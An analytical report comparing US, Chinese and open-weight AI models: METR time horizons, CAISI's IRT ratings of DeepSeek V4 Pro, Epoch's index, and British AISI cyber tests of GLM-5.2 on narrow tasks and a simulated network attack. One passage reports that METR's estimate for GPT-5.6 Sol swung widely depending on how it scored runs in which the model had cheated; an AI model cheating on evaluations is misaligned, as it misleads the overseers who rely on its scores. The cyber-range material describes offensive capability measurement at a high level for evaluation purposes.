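METR's suite consists mostly of software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons in those fields grew at generally similar rates but differed greatly in length, so Kimi's 58-minute horizon can't be assumed to hold for legal or laboratory work. Some critics doubt that time is a suitable unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum essay, questions whether tasks that are hard for very different reasons, such as factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state, belong on one scale of hours.

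Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30, and beyond that difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, the gap between Kimi and GPT-5 represents a larger difference in ability than the same ratio between shorter time horizons, such as 10 and 24 minutes.

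The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kimi's horizon could then be anywhere from 25 minutes to more than two hours. METR's averages include only people who succeeded, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would also leave the ratio between two models' horizons unchanged. Horizons are therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether a model has crossed a threshold stated in hours.

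Long tasks are scarce because it is expensive to write them and have people attempt them. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this suite as nearly saturated. METR can find a model's upper limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

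When a model succeeds on almost everything, a few disputed runs can greatly change the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate on the same suite was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

So far this problem has mainly affected American models. A Chinese model with a time horizon of four hours would be well within the range the suite can measure. METR could estimate its lag by finding which older American model had a similar horizon, even without knowing the current leader's horizon.

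Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's staff may give agents different kinds of jobs from those METR chose, so the two sets of hours aren't strictly comparable. Still, agents with horizons well over four hours on METR's chart failed about half of these tasks, which is a strong reason not to assume that a model can do real jobs as long as its horizon. This comparison includes no internal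 figures from Chinese developers, so it is unclear whether their models' performance drops more or less than that of OpenAI's when they move from tests to real work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a very long time horizon on tasks that a program can score and still be poor at work that depends on judgement.

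### Chinese models and the 2026 suite

As of August 2026, METR had published no time horizon for a Chinese model on the test suite it introduced that January. The last Chinese model in its update log, Kimi K2 Thinking, was tested on the 2025 version. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite, and louismegatron noted that none of the 14 was Chinese. METR leaves out some models because they were too far from the frontier at release, which may be why it left out the Chinese ones. It also says its capacity is limited and warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

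A missing result is therefore no evidence that a model is weak. But the newer models of 2026, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, had no METR horizon that summer to compare with their benchmark scores. British and American evaluators got other evidence of autonomy from cyber ranges, but these cover only one field. If Chinese horizons doubled every four months, as those of the leading models did, extrapolating from Kimi would give a Chinese model released in late April 2026 a horizon of about two and a half hours. This estimate is a poor substitute for a new test because it assumes that Chinese models kept pace with American ones after November 2025, which the test would need to check.

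## The US finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months

METR had no time horizon for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so in spring 2026 officials who wanted an independent estimate of the model's ability had to rely largely on CAISI. The agency published its evaluation on 1 May and concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the best US models.

### The nine benchmarks

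CAISI compared V4 Pro with three US models on nine benchmarks in five domains. For the cyber domain, it built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. In PortBench, which CAISI also wrote and keeps unpublished, a model gets a working command-line tool and must rewrite it in another programming language. OpenAI's FrontierScience combines science-olympiad problems with open-ended questions like those in PhD-level research. CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2's abstract reasoning puzzles, as held-out and uncontaminated.

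| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
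| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI ran the model on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked this set-up by reproducing the model's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That benchmark consists of single questions, so the check couldn't have caught a fault in how the model used tools over many steps, which matters for the hacking challenges and PortBench. V4 Pro's 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that its tool use worked properly, because the model got that score with the same agent software.

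On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro looks roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI contrasted these results with those on benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported, such as CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the ARC puzzles, where V4 Pro scored 33 to 39 points below GPT-5.5. CAISI had fixed its suite in advance, so it could not have added these tests after seeing V4 Pro do badly on them. However, the chart CAISI used for the contrast is more selective than the suite, because CAISI describes it as showing benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags.

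V4 Pro scores 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 44 on PortBench, which is unpublished, but this drop is no particular reason to suspect that DeepSeek trained the model for the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops from 73 to 41. PortBench is apparently just harder for weaker models, which would also explain why V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench.

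### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI turned these results into one number per model with a one-parameter version of item response theory (IRT). Each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) for every task.

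CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a similar method, explains that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if enough results overlap. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 Pro has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, which roughly matches the usual Elo scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. On that scale, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

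The scores in the table seem to show a much smaller difference. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's score of 71 percent is odds of 2.45 to 1 and V4 Pro's 32 percent is odds of 0.47 to 1, a ratio of about 5. On GPQA-Diamond, the odds are 24 to 1 and 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. These ratios are smaller because a benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 10 percent in the hard half, for a score of 50 percent. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99 percent of the easy half and 61 percent of the hard half, for a score of 80 percent. The odds for the whole test would then be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of only 4. Ratios of about 5 or less are therefore compatible with CAISI's figure of 14, but confirming it would require results for each task, which CAISI's write-up doesn't include.

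In the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, the total score contains all the information in the data about a test-taker's ability, as the opening chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains. Two models that took the same tests and got the same weighted total therefore receive the same rating, whichever tasks they solved. This means that weighted averages of the scores show roughly where V4 Pro's deficit comes from. With equal weight for each domain, GPT-5.5 averages 83.1 percent and V4 Pro 63.1. Cyber accounts for 39 percent of this 20-point gap, abstract reasoning for 33 percent, software for about 20 percent, science for 5 or 6 percent and mathematics for 2 percent. Three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, together account for 89 percent of the gap. The weights in CAISI's full fit of 16 benchmarks may differ somewhat from these, but they would have to differ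 a great deal for the other six tests to matter much.

V4 Pro's rating also supports CAISI's cost comparison. CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models' ratings differ by 51 points, which is within the combined margin of error, so it is fair to compare their costs. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures leave out the cost of failed attempts.

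### From points to months

CAISI plots each country's best public models by release date, fits a straight line to each series, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. If GPT-5.5 lies close to the US line, 460 points in eight months means the US frontier rises by about 57 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 a margin of error of 28 points each, or about half a month's progress at that rate. That margin covers only errors that arise when the statistical model is right, so the eight-month estimate may be less precise than the margin suggests.

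US progress on this scale may have sped up over the period. CAISI judges V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which would put GPT-5 near 800 points in August 2025. Opus 4.6 was 200 points higher six months later, and GPT-5.5 was another 261 points higher eleven weeks after that. The last jump may be exaggerated, because another US model could have been ahead of Opus 4.6 in February. But if progress did speed up, a straight line runs above the true path in the middle of the period, so it reaches V4 Pro's level too early and overstates the lag.

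Epoch AI found such an acceleration on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the best score grew 90 percent faster from April 2024 than before. Since September 2024, however, Epoch AI has found steady growth of 14 points a year, so the error should be small for a line fitted to recent models. Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro directly with GPT-5 also gives a lag of eight months, without fitting a line, because GPT-5 was released roughly eight months earlier.

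### One ability, five domains

The formula assumes that a single ability determines success on every task. By CAISI's ratings, Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on any task, so it should be ahead on all nine benchmarks. Instead, V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics contests. Each of those leads is small and could be due to chance. But together with Opus 4.6's large leads in cyber and abstract reasoning, they suggest that the two models have different strengths, which a single rating averages out.

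The assumption matters most where results are missing. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of a technical problem, so its rating depends on the other four domains. If it is worse at abstract reasoning than at those, the rating is too high. V4 Pro's 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on some of the 285 challenges, without saying how many, and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the predicted results add no evidence to those from the subset. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also the table's only benchmark for cyber, the domain with the widest gap.

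The one-parameter model also treats all tasks as equally informative. Richer versions of IRT add a second parameter for how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that with this parameter, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, depending on which tasks they failed. Under CAISI's version, a SWE-bench problem with faulty tests counts as much as a sound one. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well, and simplicity is an advantage when outsiders have to trust the calculation. However, this version is meant for answers that are right or wrong, and PortBench gives continuous scores. CAISI has promised a longer description of its method, which should explain how it handles those scores.

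Exam boards can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of pupils' answers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the models' abilities tend to cluster. It examines how these differences affect the reliability of IRT estimates. CAISI's fit has 35 models and well over a thousand tasks, so each difficulty estimate uses at most 35 models' results. Errors in the difficulty estimates for individual tasks partly cancel, so they have less effect on a model's overall rating.

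The choice of domains makes more difference. Leaving domains out of the equal-weight average changes how V4 Pro compares with Opus 4.6, a model about eleven weeks older:

| Domains included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 63.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 |
| All except cyber | 70.8 | 76.9 | 86.1 |
| All except abstract reasoning | 67.3 | 72.7 | 84.1 |
| Software, science and mathematics | 79.1 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
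| Cyber, software and abstract reasoning | 45.7 | 59.5 | 76.5 |

V4 Pro is 2.4 points behind Opus 4.6 on software, science and mathematics. That gap alone would suggest a lag of perhaps three or four months. On cyber, software and abstract reasoning, V4 Pro is almost 14 points behind.

Suppose, to simplify, that V4 Pro trails by two months in science and mathematics and by twelve in the other three domains, for an average of eight months. Dropping cyber would lower the average to seven months, while dropping mathematics would raise it to nine and a half. Splitting science into physics, chemistry and biology instead, each with a two-month lag and the same weight as every other domain, would lower it to just over six. CAISI's method doesn't average the lags of separate domains in this way, but its result depends on the list of domains for the same reason.

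The comparison with GPT-5 depends on that list too. CAISI has published scores for both models on four benchmarks, and V4 Pro did better on all four: 90 percent against 87 on GPQA-Diamond, 74 against 63 on SWE-bench Verified, 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 against 92 on SMT. GPT-5's scores come from 2025, when the test settings may have differed. Still, if the models are level overall, GPT-5 must be better at some of the things the other benchmarks test.

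Any choice of domains favors some models over others. CAISI fixed the benchmark suite beforehand, but it had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in cybersecurity and software. It also had good reason to include those two domains, since a government agency concerned with national security cares more about hacking than about school mathematics. The eight-month figure is a fair estimate of the lag for an official who gives the five domains equal importance.

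### Tests that outsiders can't check

Brand and Lambert (2026) made several of these objections in the Interconnects newsletter two weeks after CAISI's report. Their post, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributed the large Elo gap to the same three benchmarks and noted a weakness in each. CAISI had extrapolated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench was private, and CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

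The point about ARC-AGI-2 is the weakest. CAISI took the mean score across tasks, which the ARC Prize Foundation's official method doesn't do, but it did so for every model in its table. The scores can therefore be compared with one another, though not with those on the leaderboard. CAISI also didn't design the puzzles, which come from an outside organisation.

The privacy of PortBench is a harder problem. V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the six benchmarks that contributed little to the gap, so most of the evidence for a long lag comes from tests that outsiders can't fully repeat. CAISI's main answer is that it chose the suite in advance and gave every model the same scaffold and budget. It has also promised a description of PortBench, which would let others judge whether the tasks are sound without making the tasks public.

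Brand and Lambert also object to the plain agent that CAISI used. They argue that each model should have its own prompts and the coding tool it was trained to use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. As an example of what simple set-ups miss, they mention benchmarks that make porting a program to another language seem impossible, although developers have ported the JavaScript tool Bun with a million changed lines. PortBench has less of that problem, since GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it. Nobody has shown whether V4 Pro or GPT-5.5 would gain more from better tools. Brand thinks the real gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

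### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI publishes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of the lag for the best open-weight models, and another estimate for Chinese models in general. Two bloggers have also calculated lags from public indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose AIME scores Leech used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applies that index and the ECI to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July.

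| Estimate | Models compared | Scale | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and US frontier | IRT on 16 benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US frontier since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3.4 months |
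| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US frontier, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months (2.9 by trend lines) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US frontier, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months (6.1 by trend lines) |

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four describe nearly the same gap in capability, although they are the two figures that seem to conflict most. Epoch found that open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI likewise put V4 Pro level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best US model in its table. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. At the ECI's usual growth of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

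The shorter figure comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. To test significance, it randomly redraws the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model beats the older leader in at least 5 percent of the redraws, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if it ranks lower in 94 percent of them. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grows to six months.

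The lenient 5 percent rule produces shorter lags for models with few test results, because the greater uncertainty in their scores makes the threshold easier to reach. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, had an ECI of 151.6 in May, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The rule is a sensible precaution for officials who want to know whether an open-weight model might already match a closed one, but six months is the better of Epoch's two figures as a best estimate of the lag.

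Epoch's sample of open-weight models also differs from a sample of Chinese models, because it includes Meta's Llama models, which are American, and excludes closed Chinese models. Epoch expects its four-month estimate to be too low, for two reasons. Open models seem to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Worse performance on private benchmarks would also help explain why CAISI, with its unpublished tests, found a longer lag.

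### Why two indexes disagree about one model

CAISI and Epoch both use IRT, but CAISI fits it to individual tasks, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting it to whole-benchmark results. Epoch can therefore include tests that others ran, as long as they published the totals. Each benchmark in the ECI has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The data determine how much each benchmark counts, but adding many similar mathematics tests would still pull the index towards mathematics. CAISI prevents this by weighting domains equally, although it has to choose the domains by hand.

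Artificial Analysis calculates its index as an average of benchmark scores, using weights it sets by hand. According to the blogger scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index. The blogger treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. By these measures, Kimi K3 could be one or two months behind in usefulness and about five months behind in general capability. The five-month estimate is less certain because the blogger calculated the ECI figure from early results, some of which Moonshot had reported itself.

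The bloggers also differ from CAISI in how they find a matching date. yaroslavvb uses the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open model, which for GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4. This rule tends to shorten the lag, because the closed frontier may have passed GLM-5.2's exact level before GPT-5.4's release. Using the last closed model below that level would lengthen the lag. scaling01 reports both results as a range and adds an estimate from fitted lines, which is closest to CAISI's method. In both of scaling01's comparisons, the fitted lines gave a longer lag than the range did.

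All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the present leader requires a forecast. Using the ECI, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, by about March 2027, eleven months later. The backward-looking lag on the same scale was about half that. A lag calculated only from gaps that have closed also omits any that remain. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1-preview eleven months after its release, although DeepSeek's R1 had come out only four months after it.

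### Widening, steady or nearly closed

CAISI's chart shows the US pulling further ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap stayed fairly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 sees similar slopes in the chart's US and Chinese lines, but the same notes put R1 at about 150 points in January 2025. From there, China took fifteen months to reach V4 Pro's 800, a rise of about 43 points a month, compared with about 57 for the US. That difference would widen the gap, but it is weak evidence of a trend because it depends on a few models.

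Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models has also grown, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. But Brand and Lambert read the ECI as showing a lag that has stayed between three and seven months since R1's release. The evidence that the gap is steadily widening is therefore weaker than the evidence that it exists.

A gap can appear to shrink because an index that runs from 0 to 100 compresses differences near the top. If a leader's odds of success are always four times the follower's, their scores might be 50 and 20 percent one year, 80 and 50 the next, and 94 and 80 the year after. The gap falls from 30 points to 14, although the ratio of their odds hasn't changed. CAISI's Elo scale and the ECI avoid this problem because they have no maximum. The difference in scales may partly explain why scaling01's fitted lines had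 Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

Percentages are the least informative way to express the gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newspaper also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the best US model 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap effectively closed. China Daily is state-owned, but the figures came from American organisations. A percentage of a test score does have a fixed zero, but it doesn't show how many months the difference represents.

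Percentage differences between Elo-type ratings are meaningless, because whoever builds the scale decides where zero is. Epoch AI set its ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale, GPT-5 is 5 percent below GPT-5.5. V4 Pro, which CAISI considers about as good as GPT-5, is 37 percent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. Adding 1,000 points to every CAISI rating would reduce that gap from 37 to 20 percent without changing any prediction.

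Measuring the lag in a single field avoids the problem of choosing domains and is closer to what many officials need. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. It found a lag of about seven months in a much less sensitive skill, reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The cyber estimate is shorter than the twelve months assumed in the example above, and it covers a newer model than V4 Pro. Like any lag, it does not show whether the model can carry out an attack.

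## British and US tests of GLM-5.2 on single tasks and simulated attacks

How far a model lags in cyber capability can depend on whether the evaluator tests it on single problems or on a whole attack. In July 2026 the US and British governments both published tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both found it about four months behind the best closed models on single problems. Only the British government reported results on a simulated attack, where GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind.

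By then some press reports had treated GLM-5.2 as the equal of leading American models. Nine days after its release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described abilities rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and cited tests by two companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the scores. Semgrep had models look for a kind of flaw in web applications that lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 percent. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges. Both tests consist of narrow tasks, and a two-point lead over the better Claude Code set-up at finding one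 kind of flaw is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 matches American models at hacking.

### The American verdict and the developer's claim

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, the model was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

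China seems to have gained two months since May, when CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind, though the two estimates come from different sets of tests. CAISI again used IRT to calculate its overall rating of GLM-5.2, but none of the 15 benchmarks it included tests abstract reasoning, which accounted for about a third of V4 Pro's deficit in May. If GLM-5.2 is also weak at abstract reasoning, leaving it out shortened the measured lag.

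Z.ai's own claim was more ambitious. Its launch post, *GLM-5.2*, placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of work at a computer's command line, Z.ai reported 81 percent for GLM-5.2 and 85 for Opus 4.8. CAISI's software and cyber results show larger gaps:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
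|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On PortBench, the unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, about three times the standard error of the gap. Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent in May, so GLM-5.2 was also well behind a model older than both models in Z.ai's claim. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro. Z.ai's figures may still be accurate for the benchmarks it chose, but its claim doesn't hold for this kind of coding.

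GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to repair one fault, and by 19 points on the benchmark that involves rewriting a whole tool. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both, and the same ratio produces a smaller gap in points when scores are closer to 100 percent. The difference between the two gaps mostly reflects this effect, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 falls behind on longer jobs. Leaked knowledge may also account for part of Opus 4.8's lead on SWE-bench Verified, because its score of 87 percent is above the 83.6 percent that a model should be able to reach without such knowledge, given the benchmark's flawed tests.

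CAISI's cyber verdict is based entirely on single tasks. In ExploitBench, for example, a model gets a faulty version of the JavaScript engine used in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix, and earns points for how far it gets toward turning the fault into a working attack. The verdict is also relative to the frontier in February. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, could already score more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

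### How the British institute tests skills and attacks

For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a skill such as breaking a code or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

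| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | over 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest of the 96 narrow tasks in the full suite takes an expert about 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

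The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. It gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and counted the steps completed.

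In a narrow task, the evaluator has already isolated the problem, while on the range the model has to identify each new problem itself and use what it learned in earlier steps to solve later ones. But the range is easier than a well-defended network, because no one is trying to stop the attack and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Completing the range shows that a model can attack a small, vulnerable network, but not how well it would do against active defenders.

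### One model, two lags

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both matched more recent closed models on the narrow tasks than on the range:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | level with Opus 4.6, lag of 4 months | level with Opus 4.5, lag of 5 months |
| The Last Ones | level with Opus 4.5, lag of almost 7 months | below Sonnet 4.5, lag of over 7 months |

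AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, but V4 Pro's lag behind the frontier on the range must be longer than seven months. It did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models of its time. An official who applied the summary to both models on both tests would overrate V4 Pro's ability to work unaided.

AISI also reports that the lag has shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for this is stronger on narrow tasks, where both new lags are below that range, than on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is within it.

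Frontier models had moved well beyond this level by the summer. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes better average results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, which came close to finishing the attack. AISI cautions that its lags can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

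The security company Irregular found a similar pattern with different tests. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks, where it was comparable to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a suite of multi-stage attack scenarios, it often got through the first stages but completed none of the attacks, and the three American models did better. Irregular has worked with AISI on cyber testing, so this isn't completely independent confirmation, but it used its own tasks.

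Some of Z.ai's own results show a similar contrast. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, which contains very long jobs such as building a compiler. But it was one point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, whose projects take from a few hours to dozens of hours. GLM-5.2 can keep up on some long tasks, so length alone doesn't explain its worse results on others.

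### Why a long attack can show a longer lag

Errors add up over a long attack, as they do over METR's long tasks. If a single failure ends the run, a model that completes each step 95 percent of the time will finish a 32-step attack 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). At 90 percent per step, it will finish 3 percent of the time.

However, this can't fully explain a longer lag. If only reliability per step mattered, a model that equalled Opus 4.6 on each step would also equal it over 32 steps. The score gap between GLM-5.2 and the current leader would change with the length of the attack, but GLM-5.2 would still match the same older model.

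One possible explanation is that GLM-5.2 was slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at single problems, but the difference was too small to show up on the narrow tasks. AISI earlier reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 on the range, and GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. If all steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of about 95 percent per step for Opus 4.6 and 92 percent for GLM-5.2. On 70 tasks, a three-point difference is about two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. AISI found the two models comparable at every difficulty level, but the expert level has just eight tasks.

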